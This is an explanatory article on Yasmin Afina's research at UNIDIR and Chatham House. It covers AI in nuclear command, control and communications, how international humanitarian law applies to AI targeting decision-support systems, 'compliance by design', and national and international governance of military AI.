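# Yasmin Afina on AI in Nuclear Command and Control and the Governance of Military AI

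## Who is Yasmin Afina, and what does a reader need to know first?

Yasmin Afina is a researcher in international law and security at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. Afina studies what artificial intelligence might do in the systems states use to control nuclear weapons, how the law of armed conflict applies to software that helps pick targets, and where governments should make the rules for military AI. Between two periods at UNIDIR, Afina worked at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, and came to lead its work on AI policy.

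### Career

The University of Essex's page *Yasmin Afina* lists four law degrees: a French bachelor's degree from Toulouse (2016), a postgraduate degree in international law from Toulouse and an English LL.B. from Essex (both 2017), and an LL.M. from the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights (2018). Afina worked for UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and joined Chatham House as a research assistant in April 2019.

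Chatham House described Afina's brief as nuclear weapons systems, emerging technologies including cyber and AI, and international law, so Afina worked on both nuclear weapons and AI from early on. Afina rose to research fellow there and, according to UNIDIR's staff page *Yasmin Afina*, testified before a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems.

Afina did a doctorate in law at Essex alongside the job, with a scholarship for 2019 to 2022. The thesis, *Combat code compliance* (2025), covers the law relevant to AI targeting systems before anyone uses them. Citations may give either 2024 or 2025, because the title page is dated November 2024 and Afina deposited the text in the university's repository on 25 July 2025.

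Afina returned to UNIDIR before finishing the doctorate, probably by February 2024. The first of five regional consultations on military AI took place in Singapore on 27 February. Afina attended all five and wrote UNIDIR's account of them, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024). A second account, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), covers the five meetings of 2025.

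### UNIDIR and the forums around it

According to UNIDIR, the UN General Assembly created it in 1980 as an autonomous institution within the United Nations to conduct independent research on disarmament and international security. The Secretary-General appoints its director after consulting a board of trustees, which oversees the institute's work and finances.

UNIDIR is small. It had 71 staff and relied on voluntary contributions for 95 per cent of its budget, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025). In 2025 it received 12 million dollars from 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to UNIDIR's *Funding and support*. Money from rival powers makes it harder for any one of them to steer the institute, but it also makes UNIDIR dependent on the continuing goodwill of governments whose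 weapons it studies.

UNIDIR advises states but does not speak for them. Its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security* (2026), for instance, help governments write their own policies, and governments can choose whether to follow them. UNIDIR's publications also don't necessarily give the institute's own position. Both of Afina's consultation reports carry a notice that the author is solely responsible for the views in them, which may not match those of the United Nations, UNIDIR or its sponsors.

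Two forums come up throughout Afina's work. REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that governments have held outside the United Nations, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security.

Afina's position is close to the first of these. South Korea and Spain, which hosted the 2024 and 2026 REAIM summits, paid for the 2026 report, and Microsoft helps support the UNIDIR programme that produced it. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, lists Afina among the experts of the global commission that grew out of the first summit. These ties are a reason to read the reports' favourable remarks about REAIM with some care, though they don't show that the reports are wrong.

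### Nuclear command, control and communications

Afina uses "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) to mean all the sensors, networks, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The American lieutenant general John Shanahan explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Pentagon uses "NC3" only for the means through which the president exercises authority, such as equipment, communications and procedures. The Pentagon calls the exercise of that authority "nuclear command and control".

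Launch authority is the power to order or trigger a nuclear strike. AI could be useful in every part of NC3 without having that power. The right-hand column below lists possible uses, not known deployments.

| Function | What happens | What AI could do without launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Satellites and radars watch for missile launches | Help operators tell a launch from a false alarm |
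| Intelligence | Analysts follow other states' forces and intentions | Search images for mobile missile launchers |
| Planning | Staff write and revise plans for nuclear use | Compare draft plans and look for errors |
| Decision | A leader consults advisers and chooses | Summarise incoming reports and set out options |
| Transmission of orders | Commanders send coded orders to the forces | Find a working route when links fail |

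Software would have launch authority if it could approve a strike itself or issue a valid order that no human had given. It is comparatively easy to write a policy that forbids both. The harder cases are further up the table. For example, a satellite might detect a burst of heat that a program labels, with high confidence, as a missile launch. Officers have a few minutes to check the label, and they pass it on. If the label is wrong, the leader follows the rules but bases the decision on the program's mistake, even though nobody gave the program any authority.

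Shanahan thinks this indirect influence is less well understood than the danger of automated launch. People under stress tend to trust a machine's output too much (automation bias), and leaders may not know that AI produced some of the information they are given. AI could enter at many points, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but thought it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems. Shanahan does expect AI to be valuable, at little risk, in work such as weapon safety and security.

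### Decision support and the law on attacks

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or options to a commander, who makes the decision. A headquarters might feed drone video and intercepted radio traffic into such a system and get back a ranked list of buildings from which mortars have probably been firing.

Afina reports that states at the 2024 consultations described growing interest in using these systems for command and control. The same target-recognition software could also go into a weapon, with or without a human in the loop, meaning a person who has to approve an action before the machine takes it. So whether a program counts as decision support depends on where a military installs it as much as on how it works.

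Any attack that follows must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The three rules that matter most here are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, so a gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not the school beside it. Proportionality prohibits attacking even a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, so a commander could not destroy a crowded market to kill one sentry. The rule on precautions requires attackers to verify targets and spare civilians as far as feasible, for example by delaying a strike on a bridge until the buses have stopped running.

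Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that a commander must do everything the duties of constant care and precaution require before and during any weighing of proportionality. On that view, a system's casualty estimate does not fulfil the commander's legal duties, because the commander should already have asked whether another time, weapon or target would harm fewer people.

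The rules also contain terms that nobody has reduced to numbers. A program can estimate how many people are in a building, but deciding whether that number is "excessive" for a particular target requires judging the value of the target and of the lives around it. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) identifies such indeterminate elements as where AI puts pressure on the law, and argues that using AI leads to the "mechanization" and "objectivization" of targeting rules.

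Participants in the 2025 consultations were more hopeful, at least in principle. Afina records that some thought image recognition could help soldiers apply the principle of distinction, and that rapid data analysis could support proportionality assessments. They said this depended on whether the systems reliably helped with compliance, a stricter test than whether they worked technically.

States also have a duty that begins long before any attack. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In a legal review of this kind, a defence ministry's lawyers would want, for example, test results showing how often a drone that recognises armoured vehicles mistakes a bus for one before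 the ministry buys it. The duty binds only parties to the Protocol, though Afina notes that several other states report conducting such reviews. Decision-support systems don't fire anything themselves, so a government first has to decide whether a program that ranks targets counts as a "means or method of warfare".

### Telling Afina's views from the participants'

The two consultation reports summarise what officials and experts said in closed meetings, but they also include Afina's own judgements, sometimes in the same paragraph. A view quoted as hers may therefore be that of a diplomat or another participant.

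The subject of a sentence is the best guide to whose view it expresses. Where the subject is "a number of states" or "participants", Afina is reporting. Sentences with no such subject more often express Afina's own view, especially in the executive summaries and conclusions. The 2026 report also refers to "UNIDIR's observations", which sounds like a third source. Colleagues at UNIDIR reviewed the text, but given the notice about responsibility, it seems fairest to treat those observations as Afina's too.

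Afina writes several times in the 2024 report that differences between regions need not split the governance of military AI into incompatible pieces. Points of divergence "will not, in and of themselves, lead to fragmentation". This is Afina's own judgement and is not attributed to any participant. Afina expects it to hold most of the time, provided that states coordinate internationally and understand one another's reasons. Those conditions matter a good deal, because the disagreements in the report include whether the world needs a new treaty on military AI and whether talks should take place inside the United Nations.

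Afina attributes the claim that AI in NC3 poses an existential risk to some African states, which would give priority to the "(existential)" risks of integrating AI into NC3. Other African states considered those risks less relevant to their region, and Afina does not take a side. The brackets around "existential" are in the original and leave some doubt about whether a delegate used the word or Afina supplied it, but the states themselves ranked the risk.

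The 2026 report can be misread in a similar way. In it, participants stress that AI should have no decision-making authority in NC3, but they were speaking at round tables for companies, academics and civil society groups, which state representatives could also attend. The passage is therefore weak evidence of what governments have agreed, and it does not by itself establish Afina's own position.

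Some sentences could be either a summary of the discussion or a recommendation. The 2026 report, for example, describes "a need to strike the right balance" between access to open-source AI and the danger that armed groups will obtain it. The sentence names no speaker, though others around it do. It is safer to attribute such sentences to the discussion than to Afina.

Another difficulty is that Afina names a few governments, as when Brazil, Chile and Mexico appear on one side of a Latin American difference and Costa Rica on the other, but mostly writes "some" or "a number of", which could mean three states or thirty. The reports are therefore good evidence that a view exists among governments, but much weaker evidence of how many hold it. The doctoral thesis and the signed Chatham House papers are better sources for Afina's own arguments.

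## What does Afina say about AI and nuclear weapons?

Afina does not appear to have published a full study of AI in NC3. Afina's views on the subject are scattered across a 2020 paper on cyberattacks, a few pages in the two consultation reports, and a short 2023 article on whether nuclear inspections offer a model for regulating AI.

### Cyberattacks on command systems

In *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems*, Afina, Inverarity and Unal (2020) looked at how hackers could interfere with the systems NATO uses to command its conventional and nuclear forces. They relied on public documents and discussions with experts and officials, and warned that most of the public information dates from the Cold War. The 34 pages of main text mention AI only in one paragraph on corrupted data, a few sentences in the conclusion and a passing remark about autonomous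 cyber defence.

In data poisoning, an attacker slips false examples into the data a program learns from. A program that looks for missile launches in infrared images might learn to ignore any launch with a certain feature, and it would still pass ordinary tests if none of the test images had that feature. Commanders would then rely on its results without knowing that it misses those launches. According to Afina and colleagues, AI played no part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons in 2020, though it was slowly entering other military decisions.

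The rest of the paper is still relevant because any AI in NC3 would depend on the same hardware and networks. In October 2010, launch control centres at an American air force base lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles, apparently because vibration and heat had dislodged a circuit card. The incident had no serious consequences, but Afina and colleagues point out that a government might misread such a fault in a tense period and escalate. They also cite a 2018 Pentagon audit of seven missile-defence contractors, three of which had not found and fixed weaknesses on their classified networks.

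They think attacking NC3 would be difficult. An attacker would need money, time and detailed knowledge of secret networks, and might have to rewrite the malware whenever the target changed its configuration. They therefore warn against "false stress" as well as "false confidence", since exaggerated fears can also distort policy.

The part closest to the later debate on AI is about entanglement, the use of the same satellites, radars and transmitters for both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton, a scholar of nuclear policy, had argued that a state might mistake a conventional attack on such a satellite for preparation for a nuclear strike, or escalate early for fear of losing capabilities it would need later. Afina and colleagues take the danger seriously but object that Acton's scenarios assume states already inclined to escalate. "Escalation is a choice," they write, and leaders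 can also choose to hold back.

### What states and experts said in the consultations

The 2024 report has little on nuclear weapons beyond the split among African states over whether NC3 risks mattered to their region. Afina records that some Asian states prioritised strategic stability and nuclear affairs, while others worried more about "malicious" actors obtaining AI or about humanitarian harm. They did not necessarily see these priorities as mutually exclusive. The report also describes AI's effect on conflict as "very much speculative at this stage". It doesn't attribute this judgement to anyone, and the view is probably Afina's own.

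In the 2025 consultations, according to Afina, a number of states in West Asia and the Middle East were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. Participants feared that AI could speed up a conventional conflict in South Asia, where trust is low, to the point of nuclear use. A few states called escalation a top national priority and named decision-support systems as a cause.

The stronger language in 2025 may reflect which countries attended and when they met, rather than growing worry among governments. The two rounds grouped countries differently. The Middle East met with south-eastern Europe, the South Caucasus and Central Asia in Istanbul in 2024, and with West Asia in Islamabad in 2025. Pakistan co-hosted the Islamabad meeting about five weeks after it had exchanged missile and drone strikes with India.

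Latin American and Caribbean participants saw risks too, but they called the subject sensitive because their region has a nuclear-weapon-free zone and has long campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. Afina doesn't explain why this makes the subject sensitive, but one plausible reading is that discussing how to use AI safely in NC3 can sound like accepting that NC3 will continue to exist.

The most detailed discussion took place at the same round tables where participants rejected any decision-making authority for AI. They wanted governments to consider every use of AI in NC3, including surveillance and the early-warning functions that feed into decisions. They warned that an attacker could poison or manipulate data through a silent cyber operation before anyone switched the system on, so the victim might discover the problem only in a crisis. They also raised the issue of unequal access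 to reliable data.

Some participants thought recent events in South Asia had shown how conventional escalation can lead towards nuclear war, partly because of "AI-driven capabilities". Afina does not record which systems they meant or how those systems changed the pace of the fighting, so this remains their opinion.

### From a conventional crisis to a nuclear one

Together, these worries describe how a border clash could lead to a nuclear strike, though Afina records them separately and some come from other authors.

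If two nuclear-armed neighbours fighting a conventional war both use AI to find targets and propose strikes, each can hit more targets in a day, which leaves less time for diplomacy between rounds of strikes. The 2025 report includes this link between faster strikes and less time for diplomacy, and Afina attributes versions of it to both states and experts.

Then one side's warning system reports a launch that has not happened. Both consultation reports include this step. The 2024 report mentions erroneous early warning in places where distrust prevails, and the 2025 report adds deliberate poisoning. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), written for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani explain that the error could also be accidental, because developers have little data from real nuclear operations to train or test a model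 on. A system that does well in simulations may therefore still fail in use.

Next, the officers on duty believe the report. Afina records that some states in 2024 feared overreliance on AI could lead to escalation, but they were talking about military AI in general. Others apply this concern to NC3. Shanahan warns of "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders, and RSIS adds that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a human assessment.

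Finally, the leader has less time to decide. This step also comes from RSIS, which published the argument that AI's speed could leave too little time for deliberation and diplomacy, and from the UN General Assembly, which has expressed concern about shorter "action and response windows". Participants in the 2025 consultations, however, listed faster decision-making among the benefits of AI. Commanders planning a conventional strike may well benefit from speed, but a president who has to judge whether a warning is real would usually prefer more time.

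Nobody in this debate has put a probability on the whole path, and people could interrupt it at any point. Officers can check a satellite's report against radar, and a leader can decide to wait. Afina and colleagues made this objection to Acton in 2020. It applies here too, but it is weakest where AI takes away leaders' time to choose.

### Could AI make nuclear command safer?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) sees potential gains in operational planning and in predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when equipment will fail. In the 2010 missile incident, for example, a program that detected the circuit card coming loose could have spared the launch crews an alarming message. Lin also thinks some of the risks are inherent in machine learning, so better engineering alone would not remove them.

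Afina and colleagues were also cautiously hopeful about some uses of AI in NC3. They thought modelling and data analysis could give leaders valuable information when time was very short, and that automated tools would increasingly help find and repair weaknesses in critical systems.

Early warning is harder to assess, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but on a day without an attack it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is then

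(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent. Now suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer. That is a great improvement, because each false alarm is a chance for disaster. But the same calculation with 0.0001 in place of 0.001 gives about 0.50, so half of all alarms would still be false, and officers who had hardly ever seen the system make a mistake might stop checking.

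These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides can be right. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) makes the general point that the same technical features produce many of the risks and benefits. Whether AI makes warning safer depends partly on whether armed forces can keep people sceptical of a machine that is nearly always right.

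### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, American president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding. It also covers only the decision itself, so both countries could use AI to detect launches, assess intelligence or draft options without breaking it. Afina reports that participants in the 2025 round tables nevertheless saw it as "low-hanging fruit", meaning an easy first agreement that other nuclear-armed states could join later.

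The UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which it adopted on 1 December 2025. The first operative paragraph "demands" human control and oversight over NC3 systems, whether or not they contain AI. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI-equipped NC3 will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry this out. It calls for confidence-building measures and puts the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. It attaches the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to each substantive demand, which may reassure states that don't want to legitimise the weapons.

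The resolution is not binding, despite its strong verbs. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the First Committee approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The final vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

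Their stated reasons, as RSIS summarises them, mostly concerned the timing and content of the text rather than a wish to let machines launch missiles. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the matter until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan complained that the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, as well as differences in how states manage these systems and how much they disclose.

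Four of these governments had already endorsed human control in some form. Besides the American and Chinese statement, the UN General Assembly cites a British and French policy of keeping humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" seems to extend this policy beyond the order to fire to include warning and intelligence. The votes are therefore better evidence of who these states think should set the rules, and how one-sided they found the text, than of their views on automated launch.

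The resolution does not define its central terms. RSIS lists these questions for later talks: what human control means, what counts as oversight, and how anyone could hold a secretive state accountable. A leader who has four minutes to approve a strike that a program recommends is in control in one sense. A stricter definition might require independent sensors, a minimum time for deliberation, or officers who can explain why the program raised the alarm. The resolution also leaves unclear how far its demand extends to conventional sensors that feed into NC3, and the Assembly created no way to check compliance.

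### Is the International Atomic Energy Agency a model for AI?

In May 2023 some industry leaders and scientists compared the threat from AI to that of nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, were among those who proposed an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June, Afina and Patricia Lewis, then director of the international security programme at Chatham House, argued against the idea in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023).

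The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects civil facilities in states without nuclear weapons to check that nobody diverts material to a military programme. Afina and Lewis think this works because a bomb needs special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and even tiny traces of them can reveal a secret programme. AI is mostly software, which is harder to contain, especially when it is open-source.

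The best reply to this is that inspectors could monitor hardware. Afina and Lewis concede that training AI can take heavy investment and supercomputers, but they don't consider whether inspectors could use that as a bottleneck. Developers train the most capable models on huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that are hard to hide. An agency could count the chips and ask what the largest data centres were being used for. Its job would be harder than the IAEA's, because the same chips have many ordinary uses, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it and run it on much less hardware. The argument from physics is therefore strong for models already in circulation, but considerably weaker for training new models that are among the most capable.

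Afina and Lewis also argue that AI is a general-purpose technology that companies design for mass use, which makes it "the very opposite of nuclear weapons". But the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear power stations, so civilian use alone can't rule out inspection. The difference in scale is more persuasive, because most countries have few or no reactors, whereas AI runs on ordinary phones and computers. Inspectors could plausibly visit the largest developers but not every user.

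Their remaining premise is that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI". They feared that talk of extinction was distracting people from harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They did want existential concerns examined step by step as evidence came in. The claim was explicitly about mid-2023, and AI systems have become so much more capable since then that it can't be assumed to hold in late 2026. Requiring hard evidence is also a problem in principle, because the founders of the IAEA had Hiroshima and Nagasaki to learn from, and waiting for equally hard evidence about AI could mean waiting for a catastrophe.

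But the case against copying the IAEA doesn't depend on this premise. Strong evidence of danger would make controls more urgent without making software easier to track. Someone very worried about AI could accept most of what Afina and Lewis say about inspections and still look for stricter controls elsewhere.

Afina and Lewis suggest regulating products through something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, robust audits and an assessment of direct and indirect risks. A company might offer a model to a few hundred testers, then to selected businesses, and finally to the public. They also recommend studying how governments regulate genetically modified food and human gene editing. They favour an international body that draws on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. This body could be a new agency or an extension of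 an existing one such as the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its regulations as technology changes.

Staged release makes sense while a developer still controls access, but a regulator can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A scientific panel could settle some disputes about evidence, though it would have no power to stop anyone.

None of these models would do much about AI in NC3. A defence ministry doesn't put its warning software on the market, so a product regulator would never review it. An agency closely modelled on the IAEA would miss it too, because IAEA inspections are meant to keep civil nuclear material out of weapons programmes in states without nuclear weapons, and NC3 belongs to nuclear-armed states.

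## How does Afina think international law should be built into military AI?

Product regulators and nuclear inspectors may be unable to oversee a defence ministry's software, but the ministry still has to obey IHL, and it decides what to buy and on what terms. In the doctoral thesis, Afina argues that a state's duties under IHL begin while engineers are designing, training and testing a targeting system, and calls this approach "compliance by design".

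Afina gave similar advice to a House of Lords committee in March 2023, while still at Chatham House. When a member asked each witness for one recommendation to the government, Afina suggested concentrating on the early stages of the life cycle, because AI developers too often treated law and ethics as an afterthought (transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). Lisvane, who chaired the committee, has also written that the government must embed legal and ethical principles at all stages of design, development and deployment.

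### The legal argument

Afina assumes that armed forces will develop AI for targeting whatever critics say, and asks what existing law requires of them. The thesis deliberately covers software that isn't part of a weapon, which a debate confined to autonomous weapons would leave out. As an example, Afina told the Lords about a US National Security Agency program that searched mobile-phone data for al-Qaeda couriers and wrongly picked out an Al Jazeera journalist. The program couldn't carry out an attack itself, but an attack based on its output would have been unlawful.

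Several treaty provisions support building in the law early. Article 36 requires the states it binds to review a weapon's legality as early as its "study" and "development". The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to "respect and to ensure respect" for their rules in all circumstances, a broad duty with little detail about software.

Afina's most distinctive argument starts from the rule on precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The article requires "constant care" in military operations and gives specific duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Because these duties cover planning, they must begin before anyone fires. In a 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets "military operations" broadly, to include other activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Afina takes this to cover intelligence work. Planners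 increasingly rely on software for that work, and poor results from it limit how careful their decisions can be. Afina concludes that states must have such software developed, trained and tested with the rule on precautions in mind.

The last step is the easiest to dispute, because an engineer who labels images in peacetime, years before a war, neither plans an attack nor decides on one. Afina's solution is to put the duty on the state that buys the system, which must then make demands of its contractors. A sceptic could accept nearly all of the practical advice without extending Article 57 this far, because a commander who relies on a badly tested tool has arguably failed to take precautions at the time of the attack. If a ministry buys a system trained on carelessly prepared data but never uses it, the ministry may already have failed in its duty on Afina's reading, but not on the narrower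 one.

The duty covers only what is feasible, which many states interpret as what is practically possible in the humanitarian and military circumstances, so Afina doesn't expect perfect data. A state that did everything it reasonably could, including setting conditions for its contractors, would not necessarily violate the duty if some errors remained. But cleaning data is slow and expensive, so developers may be tempted to skimp on it. Afina thinks a state could be in legal difficulty if it deliberately skipped feasible checks.

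### From training data to a commander's decision

Suppose a ministry orders a mortar-finding program like the one described earlier. The program works from drone images and also estimates how many civilians are nearby.

The first requirements concern the training data. Afina warns that outdated information about military objectives could lead forces to attack a civilian building. The duty to verify targets can therefore become contract terms: every image has a date and a source, a second analyst checks a sample of the labels, and the contractor corrects errors and keeps the data up to date after delivery. The contractor also has to guard against data poisoning. Afina also wants the data to cover the range of situations in which the program will be used, such as a school full of displaced families, which would be missing if all the images dated from before the fighting.

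The next step is testing. Suppose the program classifies 960 of 1,000 test buildings correctly, but 30 of its 40 mistakes fall among the 60 buildings where displaced families are sheltering. Its overall accuracy is 96 per cent, but it is wrong about half the buildings where a mistake could kill the most civilians. A ministry that took distinction seriously would set a separate maximum error rate for shelters, schools and clinics, and would test the program in places like those where its forces expect to fight. The law doesn't specify that maximum, and Afina says the required accuracy has to take account of missing data and the messiness of war, so someone in the ministry must choose a number and defend it.

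Once in use, the program puts a house at the top of its list and estimates that five civilians live next door. Precautions can also shape what the screen shows. It could show when the drone took the last image, give a range of two to nine people instead of a single figure, and warn the commander that the program did badly on this type of building in tests. Afina told the House of Lords that users should be able to adjust the information they see, much as drivers do with a navigation app. Afina also described a company's pop-up that freezes the decision until an operator confirms that the target is lawful. This makes someone answer the question, but a tired officer may start clicking "yes" out of habit.

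If neither waiting until morning nor using a smaller weapon would spare the neighbours, the commander has to judge whether the attack is proportionate. That judgment may depend on whether the mortar is shelling a field hospital or has run out of ammunition. Software can help establish such facts, but the contract can't turn the judgment into a technical requirement by specifying how many civilian deaths destroying the mortar would justify.

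Afina told the Lords that a system that has passed a legal review won't necessarily remain compliant, and recommended constant monitoring and auditing. In the thesis, Afina likewise argues for an "iterative" review process. In the mortar example, the ministry might keep repeating the shelter test after buying the system, with each software update and whenever the army moved to a new region. It is less clear who should do the auditing. Afina didn't want companies to audit their own systems, but acknowledged that commercial and military secrecy make it hard to give outside auditors access.

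### Can software make a judgement that depends on context?

Other experts told the same Lords committee that AI could not cope with the complex context of combat and probably never would, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who testified alongside Afina, argued that the law binds states and the people who act for them, so nobody can fully automate the assessments that distinction and proportionality require.

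The technical objection is weaker now, because AI systems interpret images, reports and ambiguous instructions far better than they did in 2023, and "never" is a risky prediction. Boulanin's objection doesn't depend on what AI can do, because a person would still have to answer for the attack even if a program could reliably predict what a reasonable commander would decide. Some people are nevertheless trying to put part of this judgement into software. *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with military practitioners, examines attempts to encode the legal idea of reasonableness and to raise users' trust with confidence scores.

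Afina has a partial answer, because compliance by design, as Afina describes it, doesn't require anyone to write proportionality into code. In the thesis, Afina assumes that human commanders will keep a role, and examines how developers can make the commanders' judgement effective. Afina told the House of Lords that developers should ask at the outset whether a task is worth giving to AI at all. Human involvement might be necessary in densely populated areas, for example, while in very fast situations human slowness might itself be a legal liability. One section of the thesis is about "the legal requirement for contextualisation capabilities", which suggests Afina thinks developers must provide for context rather than give up on design because of it.

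This answer depends heavily on the assumption about commanders. An officer who has to approve a hundred recommendations in a shift could exercise almost no judgement, even if every feature in the mortar example worked. A design requirement would then have to limit the number of recommendations as well as improve their quality.

The thesis also covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and this gap has grown since Afina wrote it. Afina's reason was that most or all known military development was of this kind, yet the thesis cites a 2024 press report on the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's technology for American war-fighting forces. Large language models are not built for one task, and a defence ministry can't clean the enormous datasets that a company has already used to train one. The ministry can still control the data it adds and run its own tests, so legal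 compliance for these models would probably have to depend more on testing.

### Contracts, doctrine and other tools inside the ministry

*The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) looks at how armed forces could put such requirements into practice. Afina wrote it with Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the UNIDIR programme where she works. They define "tactical governance" as the internal procedures a defence ministry uses to influence a technology over its life cycle. They focus on these procedures partly because new treaties are currently hard to negotiate, and partly because existing legal duties still need translating into practical guidance.

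Procurement probably gives a ministry the most leverage. In a call for tenders, it can demand transparency, tests for bias and tests in which specialists deliberately try to fool the system. Companies that want the contract have to comply, even though no law requires it. Prizes and research grants can reward reliable systems before a ministry is ready to buy anything, and an ethics board can question a project while it is still an idea. France has had a permanent defence ethics committee since January 2020. Later, military doctrine can set out for officers what a system is for and where its limits are. Persi Paoli and Afina accept that states may keep such doctrine secret, but suggest publishing a short unclassified summary.

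This approach is weak because a ministry can usually waive its own rules. If a war is going badly, the officials who wrote the shelter test into the contract may decide to skip it. Persi Paoli and Afina acknowledge that these internal controls vary in strength between states, and that states align them only where doing so gives a military advantage. Tactical governance therefore won't do much to restrain a government that doesn't want to comply, though it can help one that does.

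### The UNIDIR guidelines for national strategies

Governments also have to decide what the ministry should demand. Afina drafted UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) to help them make such decisions for defence and domestic security, which most national AI policies at the time left out or barely covered. States contributed through focus groups in March 2024, as did members of UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which brings together governments, companies and researchers.

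The guidelines set out 19 steps for writing and adopting a strategy and ten for carrying it out. In condensed form, the order is:

1. Officials settle the concept, objectives, desired outcomes and scope, and divide up the work.
2. They consult first within government and then outside it.
3. They assess international and national politics, existing AI policy, international law, ethics, technical standards and security risks.
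4. They draft the strategy collectively and decide whether to publish it.
5. They review the draft and adopt it.
6. They name the bodies responsible for implementation, set deadlines, and create mechanisms for oversight, verification and review.

International law comes eleventh among the 19 steps, after officials have chosen the strategy's objectives and scope. This is a little surprising, since Afina wants law to come in at the beginning. Governments are free to change the order, though, and bring their lawyers in earlier.

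The second half of the guidelines covers what a strategy should contain, under 12 headings. The first is data, including whether training and test data are suitable and when developers may use proxy data, which stands in for something they can't observe directly. The phone records in Afina's al-Qaeda example were proxy data, used in place of evidence that someone was a courier. Seven other headings cover legal compliance, ethics, machine learning, the life cycle, staff and training, work with companies, and transfers of technology to and from other countries. The remaining four cover defence uses, security uses such as policing, critical infrastructure, and preparation for emergencies.

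UNIDIR describes a strategy as a "living" document that a government improves through use, so review is planned from the start. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) add in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that having one national body coordinate oversight and implementation could be useful, or even necessary. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires member states to designate authorities with distinct responsibilities for civilian AI.

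The guidelines say the benefits of having a strategy include public oversight and the chance for a state to explain how it thinks international law applies to military AI. Both benefits will probably be small if the government classifies the document. Whether to publish it is therefore one of the most important decisions in the process, and the guidelines leave that decision to each state.

It is hard to tell how much influence the guidelines have had. The programme for the New York launch, UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the development of national strategies on AI* (2024), lists speakers from France, Kenya and Singapore. Their participation shows interest, but not that any of these countries used the guidelines to write a strategy. Afina reports that by 2025 states in several regions had written, reviewed or begun to carry out national strategies, and partly credits the regional consultations.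 That credit is Afina's own judgement about meetings that UNIDIR facilitated, and some of these states might well have acted anyway. UNIDIR dropped the word "draft" from the title of the 2026 version.

### What participants chose in the procurement exercise

At each of the five consultations in 2025, UNIDIR ran an exercise that made participants prioritize safeguards, since a real ministry has limited time and can't ask for all of them at once. Participants had to buy three fictional AI systems on a two-month schedule: an electronic warfare system (to disrupt an enemy's signals, for example), a swarm of uncrewed surveillance vehicles, and a decision-support system. For each system, every participant picked three safeguards from a list of ten. Afina gives the results as shares of the votes in each region.

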